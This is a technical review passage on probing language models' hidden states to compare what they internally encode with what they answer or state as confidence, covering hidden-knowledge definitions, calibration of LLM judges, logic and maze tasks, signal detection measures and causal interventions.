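An AUC calculated over many questions rewards a probe for recognising hard questions as well as for recognising wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues remove the first ability from the test by comparing only answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring function S, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number:

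K = share of (correct, wrong) answer pairs in which S(correct) > S(wrong)

The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question, but the experiment uses one phrasing. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a higher average K, by a statistically significant amount, than every external function.

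Under this definition, adding a constant to all scores leaves K unchanged, so a threshold offset, a common cause of inflated gaps, cannot produce hidden knowledge. The definition also separates knowledge of the answer from a signal of uncertainty, which could be enough to reject individual answers.

#### The experiment

1. The researchers took about 1,700 questions about four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. Such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.
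2. For each question, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each produced one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones.
3. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of questions, the researchers added it.
4. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared the candidates with the reference answer and labelled them.
5. Three external functions scored every candidate: the probability of generating it, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Scores that the models wrote out as numbers did poorly in early trials, so the researchers left them out.
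6. The internal function was a logistic regression on one hidden state, trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each supplied the correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature.

The last step is meant to ensure that the model knows the answers to the training questions. If the correct answers had come from questions the model knew and the wrong answers from questions it didn't, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer.

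The probe had a higher average K than all three external functions in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40% (a K of 0.70 against 0.50, for example), with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, and it accounts for Llama's small gap because it identified many correct answers that Llama was unlikely to generate.

One question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine.

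| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers first but gives all six candidates a probability below 0.5, so it would reject them all at the usual threshold.

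#### Weak points in the comparison

Unlike P(True), the probe was trained on labels from 2,000 questions. The definition also requires the probe to beat every function of the token probabilities, but the experiment tests only three, all untrained. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes on a few dozen logits recovered much of the information about a picture in the hidden states. A classifier trained on logits from the same 2,000 questions would be a closer match for the probe and might reduce the gap.

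Ties may also have lowered P(True)'s score. K counts a tie as a failure, and in the example "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980. The P(True) values in the table match what a common 16-bit number format would produce, in which such margins change in steps of about 0.125. Rounding could therefore have caused this tie and, with hundreds of candidates, many others. Giving half a point for each tie, or recalculating at higher precision, would show how much of the gap ties explain.

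#### Answers the model never generates

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues report that in 9% of questions the probe still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gives that answer a probability below 0.01. They describe these as facts the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

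The training data makes it less likely that the probe learned only how probable an answer is. The correct examples were greedy answers, which are likely, and the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, so a probe that had learned only likelihood would rank the improbable reference answer low. But each correct example also had to match the reference answer's wording exactly, so the probe may have learned to prefer names in the database's standard form, which the added reference answer always has. Replacing that answer with a paraphrase would test this.

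The practical gains are smaller than the 40% gap suggests. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly when each method picks one answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Model | Greedy answer | Most probable sample | Probe's choice | Probe's choice, reference answer added | A correct answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
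| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 49.8 |

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains only half a point over the most probable sample. A high K requires most pairs to be in the right order, whereas choosing an answer depends on which candidate is ranked first. On average, the probe picks a correct answer for just over half of the questions where the samples contain one.

### Stated confidence

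P(True) uses a probability that users never see. Many applications instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is often nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. Linear probes separate right from wrong answers to the same questions with AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The entropy of the logits, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, also does much better than the stated number, so the output probabilities contain at least some of the information that number lacks.

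One possible cause is that answering and rating interfere with each other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was +0.26, but fell to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same prompt.

#### Calibration and discrimination

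Studies of stated confidence usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicts future events has an ECE of 0.093 for its stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe.

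A probe can have a lower ECE than the model's stated confidence without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the probe learns the overall accuracy from its training labels. For example, a model that is correct on 67% of questions and always reports 67% confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

#### A probe for judges that reason

This distinction matters for *Calibrating LLM Judges*, in which a probe estimates the chance that a judge's verdict is correct. The judge reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The probe then reads the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. Its training minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability ŷ and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

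Brier score = average of (ŷ − y)²

The expected value of this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual chance of being right. For verdicts that are right 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 and 0.30 for predicting 1.

The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts and compared it with the judge's stated confidence and with repeated sampling, which runs the judge ten times and uses the share of runs that agree with the majority. On JudgeBench, which was not part of the training data, they found:

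| Judge | ECE: stated | ECE: ten samples | ECE: probe | AUC: stated | AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
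| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The J1 models are versions fine-tuned for judging. For the first six judges, the probe's calibration error is 37 to 58% lower than that of the stated confidence, and the probe needs about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. But its AUC is only 0.2 to 5.6 points higher, and for GPT-OSS it is lower. Most of the benefit therefore comes from putting confidence on the right scale. None of the baselines used the 4,000 labels, and rescaling the stated confidence with them might achieve much of the same improvement. The prompt also includes an instruction to express any doubts in the reasoning, so the probe can draw on hedges already in the text.

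Results on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, support this reading. The probe is worse calibrated than stated confidence for all seven of these judges. For J1 Llama 8B, the ECE is 0.190 for the probe and 0.007 for stated confidence. The researchers attribute this to the probe's caution, which they consider desirable in medicine or law. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned how often the judge is right on the training data. J1 Llama 8B is right on 54 to 72% of the items across the training sets but on 84% of RewardBench. If the probe consistently underestimates the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, its average prediction there is about 0.65, which is within the range of accuracies in the training sets.

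The stated confidence is equally insensitive to how often the judge is right. By the same calculation, it averages about 0.81 on JudgeBench, where the judge is right 55% of the time, and about 0.84 on RewardBench, where it looks well calibrated because the judge happens to be right about that often.

### Training a model to report what its probe reads

If a probe gives a more accurate confidence estimate than the model states, the probe's predictions can serve as training targets for the model. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) uses this method on eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence averaged 95 to 99%. For seven of the eight, linear probes separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.88.

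One method fits a probe to predict whether a model's answers are correct, then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to state the probe's output as its confidence in each answer. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence after fine-tuning recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

At 70 billion parameters, the method needed a second training stage and still closed only 66% of the gap. That figure uses the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the number in the text. On GSM8K, the same measure reached an AUC of 0.862, higher than the probe's. The paper reports that this measure worked wherever the written confidence failed, so here too some of the apparent loss came from the last decoding step.

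The paper interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which information about correctness exists in the model but doesn't reach the position where it states its confidence. The success of fine-tuning is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because training on thousands of targets can also teach a model new cues for difficulty. Such training also doesn't require a probe. *ConfTuner* (2025) improves stated confidence without any intermediate estimate of confidence, using a loss that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) finds that the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with its uncertainty in a separate run better than chance even before fine-tuning, and that training strengthened this agreement.

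### Predicting success before answering

A probe can also predict whether a model will succeed before the model has written anything. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested this on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B wrote one program for each task, and 40.1% of the programs passed the tests. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, which programs would pass.

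Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657, and nonlinear models given only the length did no better. The probe still reached 0.842 after linear regression removed length from every coordinate of the hidden state, so its signal is more than prompt length. Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty using only the training data in each split, and each task appeared only once, so near-copies of a task's attempts could not leak into the test set.

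The probe's prediction depends only on the prompt, so it isn't a judgement of the program's quality; there was no program to judge. If the model wrote a correct program and a wrong one for the same task, both would get the same prediction. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the probe's K would then be zero, because every pair would tie.

The probe may simply have learned how hard each task is. LiveCodeBench divides its tasks into easy, medium and hard. Suppose the three groups were equally large and the model solved 85%, 30% and 5% of their tasks, respectively. These rates are invented, but they give an overall pass rate of 40%, like the real one. A predictor that used only the difficulty group would then have an AUC of 0.87, almost as high as the probe's. The study doesn't control for difficulty group. It also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so a probe that recognised tasks requiring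 long programs could predict some of the failures.

Comparing a probe's predictions before and after the answer shows roughly how much the answer adds. In the TriviaQA results of Orgad and colleagues, the AUC rises from 0.76 at the end of the question to 0.85 at the exact answer for Mistral, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for Llama. The probe therefore achieved much of its success on these questions before the model had answered. On the mathematics dataset the rise is much larger, from 0.72 to 0.92 and 0.95 for the two models. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that, at most layers, probes have a lower calibration error after the model has solved a problem than before.

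A developer could use the earlier prediction to send hard tasks to a stronger model without paying for a failed attempt. It is unknown whether this requires a probe, because the code study didn't collect Qwen3-4B's own estimate of its chance of success or compare the probe with any other score from the model's output.

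## Controlled experiments in which the right verdict is known exactly

Reference answers and program tests give more reliable labels than human votes. But the models in those experiments wrote their own answers, and a probe can detect differences in length or completeness instead of correctness. Villuri and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked models to write logical conclusions, so they switched to a task in which the model only checks a conclusion it did not write.

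In these experiments, logic determines the correct verdict, so a probe has no annotators' habits to learn. A one-word reply also adds no text that could give the verdict away. The experimenter can then compare the hidden state, the margin and the answer on the same items to find the step at which the judgement is lost.

### A logic task with one altered detail

The task uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written for 20 subject areas, which makes 600 arguments. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a version of that conclusion that differs by a single edit.

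Of the 600 edits to conclusions, 527 reverse a statement, 46 substitute something else mentioned in the premises, and 27 swap parts between the two halves of the sentence. In one swap, the valid conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, and the altered version exchanges "application" and "module".

A language model made these edits and could have left traces of its style, so Villuri and colleagues used fixed rules to produce another 503 altered conclusions. They also held out whole proof structures, so the probe could not succeed by recognising one it had seen in training.

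### Splitting the gap

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 503 conclusions made by rules, just as it had to the 1,200 in the balanced set. These are its results on the balanced set, now with a fitted threshold:

| Reading | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| Margin, threshold at zero | 0.887 | 50.0% |
| Margin, fitted threshold | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.964 | 89.8% |

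The average margin lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted one number, a new threshold of about 2.93, and tested it, like the probe, on held-out structures. The gap of 39.8 points between the probe and the answer then splits into two parts:

- moving the threshold: 81.0 − 50.0 = 31.0 points
- replacing the margin with the probe: 89.8 − 81.0 = 8.8 points

About 78% of the gap can therefore be closed using only the logits of YES and NO, without access to hidden states. The remaining 8.8 points reflect the probe's better ranking. If the scores for valid and altered conclusions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(z(AUC)/√2), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. This gives 80% for the margin and 90% for the probe, close to the measured values, so a better threshold could hardly improve either.

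Subtracting the median margin also gave 81.0%, and it needs no labels here because half the conclusions are valid. A common alternative is to estimate the offset from prompts with placeholder text instead of real content, but this reached only 55.9%. The fitted threshold worked on new proof structures but only partly on new wordings of the question. Accuracy was 77 to 83% where the two wordings had similar offsets and 63 to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

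Preference training did not create this fault. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has had no preference training, already had a margin AUC of 0.91 and an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that the small model learned to hide its verdict to please people.

### Larger models and unusable replies

The threshold problem disappears in the larger Qwen3 models, but another fault appears in the largest:

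| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its replies contain neither answer word and so count as wrong. Of its other replies, 93.7% are correct. Comparing the probe only with the free replies would show a gap of roughly ten points at 8B, most of it due to replies in the wrong format.

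The probe's remaining advantage at 4B and 8B is small, though the confidence intervals for the difference in AUC just exclude zero. The probe correctly classified 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items that the 4B model answered wrongly in its free replies. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have misclassified about 30 items that the model got right. The net gain is 22 items out of 1,200.

Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family, had a margin AUC of 0.963 and a probe AUC of 0.990. Villuri and colleagues say they trained this probe on Qwen3-0.6B and applied it to Phi-3.5, and they take the result as evidence that the two models perform the same computation. But Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states have 1,024 numbers and Phi-3.5's have 3,072, so the same probe weights cannot fit both. The probe AUC more likely comes from a new probe trained on Phi-3.5's own states and, if so,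 doesn't show that the models share a direction.

### Changing the prompt

If the threshold is the main fault, rewording the prompt should change accuracy mainly by moving the margins up or down together. The researchers tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, making 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of −0.93 with the size of the offset, and it was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

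Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a large enough offset pushes any model to 50% on a balanced set. The stability of the ranking is better evidence. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. Fitting a threshold for each configuration reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2.

#### Letters as labels

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every altered conclusion above almost every valid one. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUC of 0.97. The model evidently distinguished the two kinds of conclusion but swapped their letters. A developer who uses letters as labels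 would need a few items with known answers to notice the reversal.

#### Worked examples and written reasoning

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81.9%, almost the same accuracy as fitting a threshold gave. The examples moved the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 but raised the AUC only from 0.880 to 0.893, so in this experiment they worked mainly by recentring the margins. They also changed the ranking somewhat, since the margins with and without examples had a rank correlation of 0.79.

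Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margins could achieve and about equal to the probe's 89.8% without reasoning. The model may have reached the verdict through further computation, or the reasoning may have helped it use information the probe had already detected in its hidden states. Villuri and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

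### Whether the probe detects logic

An altered conclusion may also sound less plausible than a valid one, even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises. To measure this, the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, or replaced them with another argument's, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. The AUC was 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with the wrong ones, compared with 0.962 with the right ones, so much of the probe's success comes from the conclusion alone.

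The effect depends on the type of edit. For negated conclusions, the probe's AUC was 0.933 without premises. For edits that swap who does what to whom but keep almost the same words, it was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. Over all 73 altered conclusions with the same or nearly the same words as the valid ones, the AUC was 0.897. On the full task, a simple measure of the words shared by the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642.

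These checks are good evidence that Qwen3-0.6B relates the conclusion to the premises. But the clearest evidence comes from a small group of items, and reversed statements make up 88% of the altered conclusions in the main test. The paper reports results by type of edit for the probe but not for the margin, so the 8.8 points left after the threshold correction could be larger or smaller on the items that require logic.

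*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also compares clean problems with corrupted versions of them, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the problem. The paper notes that a probe could still identify the corrupted version from the digits, units, size or length of the corrupted number.

#### A maze without surface cues

A second task removes such cues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left" and "2 units up", and the model must classify a stated final position as correct or wrong. Each wrong position is the correct final position of another path with the same number of moves, so correct and wrong positions have exactly the same distribution. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of 0.500.

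Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little signal for either to detect. The probe's low score matters because a probe that found a strong signal on every task would be suspect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

On these short paths, the threshold explains much less of the gap than it did in the logic task. The normal approximation gives a best accuracy of about 56% for the margin and 65% for the probe, so moving the threshold would recover only about 6 of the 15 points between the model's constant answer and the probe. The slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B fits the threshold explanation better, with a margin AUC of 0.799 and accuracy rising from 52.5% to 70.9% after correction. The 78% figure therefore applies only to one model on one task, and even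 in that model, most of the information about the verdict can be lost before the margin.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long separated these two kinds of error in people. In signal detection theory, an observer listening for a faint tone has some amount of internal evidence on each trial and answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without the tone, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Two observers with the same sensitivity can have very different error rates if one needs more evidence to answer "yes".

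Sensitivity can be calculated from the AUC, and the criterion from the rate of correct "yes" answers (hits, H) and the rate of mistaken ones (false alarms, F):

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, 2 to 0.92 and −1 to 0.24. Qwen3-0.6B had fair sensitivity on the logic task but an extreme criterion. Its d′ was 1.72 along its answer direction, or 75% of the 2.28 along the probe's direction. For the 4B model, both values were 3.74.

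### Judging who wrote a text

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied signal detection theory to a judgement with a different kind of exact label: whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The first of its three collections had 300 chat messages, either written by students or imitated by AI models, and cut to their first 25 words. The second had 103 segments of local newspaper articles and AI articles based on the same facts, and the third had 119 pairs of textbook summaries. The model answered with one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The score was the difference between the log probabilities of the two words, averaged over both orders of the options.

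The experiment compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, first by imitating example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually by rewarding preferred answers. Each pair received the same plain prompt. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with positive values when AI texts get the stronger preference for "KI":

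| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
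| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). With three prompts, the average fall was 0.29. Individual results are less reliable, because only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every prompt. The rise for OLMo 3 on textbooks is also doubtful, because that model put only about 30% of its probability on the two answer words. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the changes appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

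The probes did far better than the answers, but their success is weak evidence of a hidden judgement of authorship. A classifier that counted words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, above the probes' median, and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before the first layer, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chat messages. The relevant cues are largely ordinary word choice and style, which any model that reads the text will represent.

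#### Why the order matters

Many of the models' answers ranked the texts backwards. For post-trained Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments, a d′ of −1.01 means that the human text got the stronger preference for "KI" in about 76% of pairs. A misplaced threshold cannot cause this, because moving the threshold leaves the order of the margins unchanged. Laubrock therefore argues that a misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the gap between probes and answers.

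The letter labels in the logic task also produced a backwards ranking, but it was almost perfectly backwards, so reversing it would make it almost entirely correct. Reversing Qwen3's judgements of newspaper texts would raise the AUC only to 0.76, compared with about 0.97 for the median probe. Qwen3's answer depends mostly on something other than the features that best separate these texts.

An analysis of 34 text properties suggests why scores on the chat messages fell below chance. Most post-trained models treated long words, many nouns and low readability as signs of AI. In this collection, the AI messages imitated a casual group chat, and the human messages contained more nouns and long words. A fixed rule of this kind can work on one type of text and fail on another. Probes for Gemma and Qwen3 trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages backwards, with a median d′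 of about −0.5. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that a model's hidden states hold the right verdict while its answer reports the opposite.

Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt raised sensitivity (d′) in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages, so part of the mistake can be corrected. Post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five direct comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B on the chat messages, d′ with 16 examples was 0.48 for the base model and −0.27 for the post-trained model.

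#### Misplaced criteria

Threshold errors were common too. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In a pilot test, four commercial models labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI-written. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave confidence ratings that ranked the messages backwards, with AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34, but Claude Opus 4.6's ratings had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90. Claude's failure to recognise AI messages, including its own, therefore looks more like a threshold problem. Backwards rankings may be less common in larger models, but four models are too few to establish that.

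To test whether sensitivity and criterion behave as separate quantities in language models, Laubrock also changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. An ideal observer would move every log-odds score by ln 16, or 2.77, and leave the ranking unchanged. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "KI", and failed to move only where the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Sensitivity (d′) changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Base models moved their scores by 0.18 to 1.40, much less than the ideal observer would, while five of the six post-trained models moved theirs too far, by 3.67 to 10.93.

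### Negated statements

The authorship texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the main measurements with public statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Each of the 748 true statements had a false partner that differed in one fact. With this many pairs, the method can give a d′ of at most 4.54.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base |
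|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 |

Here post-training fixed the answers of the four base models that handled negation badly, though the two Gemma base models gave the answer words little probability. Post-training changed most models' answers much less on affirmative statements about diverse facts. The answers of OLMo 2's base model already scored close to its probe on these statements (1.79 against 2.15), so there was less to fix.

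The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, which is a threshold error, but Apertus also ranked the statements backwards, as it would if it ignored the word "not". For example, "Bokaro is not in China" is true but becomes false without the "not". A probe trained on plain statements supports this explanation because it also ranked the negated ones backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus.

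Laubrock interprets the perfect probe scores as showing that these base models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result. The test doesn't establish this, because every statement in the set is negated. A probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the city and country match and learning from its labels that a match means "false". The base models may never have computed whether the negated statement was true. A probe trained on both plain and negated statements could not use this shortcut.

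After supervised fine-tuning, the probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. So the training may have taught the models to process negation as well as to report the result. Laubrock investigated this by swapping hidden states between versions of a model.

A third judgement was whether a hotel review is genuine. The probes had a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, and the models' answers had a d′ of 0.00 to 0.86. The base models rated positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones, and this tendency explained 41 to 90% of the variation in their scores. Post-training removed most of this tendency in every model except OLMo 3, but the answers did not consistently improve.

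### Analogies in sermons and stories

The kind of judgement can also affect whether a gap appears. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and prompts on two tasks whose labels come from how the dataset was built or from an expert. In the narrative task, the model must find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. In the rhetorical task, it must find phrases that run parallel to a given phrase in Augustine's Latin sermons.

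The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every other candidate. The prompted models gave each of 20 candidates a score from 0 to 10.

| Method | Narrative | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, linear probe | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, small neural network on hidden states | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Distance between the phrases alone | – | 0.98 |
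| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted, and that it encodes narrative analogies only weakly. However, the fivefold gap in the rhetorical task may arise because the probes had information about position that the prompted model lacked. The researchers computed the hidden states from the whole sermon, so those states also reflect position, while the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove such cues. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a classifier that uses only the distance between phrases beats every probe (fourth row).

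The agreement on narratives is also hard to interpret. When prompted, the small model ranked a true match above a false one in 49% of story pairs, which is no better than guessing. The two scores of 0.35 could also both be close to chance, because random rankings can give a mean average precision of 0.35 if about a third of the candidates are true matches, and the paper doesn't state that share.

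## Interventions: whether the model uses what a probe reads

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, experimenters change a hidden state while the model is running and observe whether its answer changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who did this with 41 of their judges, separate three claims:

1. Decodability: a probe can predict the human label from the hidden states.
2. Causal influence: changing the hidden states changes the judge's verdict.
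3. Causal use: the judge relied on the information the probe reads when it formed its own verdict.

The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose a judge compares two answers, and its hidden state has one coordinate, q, for how much better the first answer is and another, l, for how much longer it is. The judge's margin is m = l, so it always prefers the longer answer. A probe can read q, so the judgement is decodable. Replacing the hidden state with one from another pair changes l and can flip the verdict, so the hidden state has causal influence. The third claim is still false, because the verdict never depends on q.

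Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction wouldn't reveal whether the model uses the quality information the probe reads. On a benchmark where the better answer is usually shorter, the best probe might read 2q − l, where q is quality and l is length. A step of size α along that direction changes the margin by −α/√5, which can flip the verdict, but only because the step also changes l.

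A developer who only wants more accurate ratings doesn't need the third claim, since the probe is useful whether or not the judge relies on the same information. The claim matters for explaining a judge's errors, or for saying that it based its verdict on one thing and reported another.

### Four techniques

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Experimenters can change the output of either one, or change the hidden state itself.

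Activation patching copies a vector from a run on one prompt into the same place in a run on another prompt. If the verdict changes to match the first run, the copied vector carries something that affects the verdict. But copying a whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it affected the verdict.

Ablation removes something, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or by deleting one direction û (a vector of length one) from the hidden state:

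h′ = h − (û · h) û

If a behaviour disappears when part of the model is deleted, but not when random parts of the same kind are deleted, it depended on that part. The experimenter needs this comparison because deleting almost anything can damage a model.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αû. It shows that the direction can change the answer, though a large α can produce hidden states that never occur in normal use.

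The logit lens changes nothing in the model and only shows at which layer the final verdict becomes readable.

### Where a verdict can be changed

When Mukherjee and Sitaram patched hidden states at different depths, the verdict first flipped reliably at a median of 0.58 of the way through the layers. The logit lens first gave the final verdict at 0.91. In a model with 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 19 and 29. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching flipped the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first gave the final verdict. The depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and a few pairs of items per judge.

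They suggest that a middle layer can hold the information that determines the verdict in a form that later layers use but the lens can't yet decode. Or the patched vector may hold only inputs to the verdict, such as which answer is longer, which later layers then combine. Either way, the patch shows that the middle layers influence the verdict, but not that they do so through a judgement of quality.

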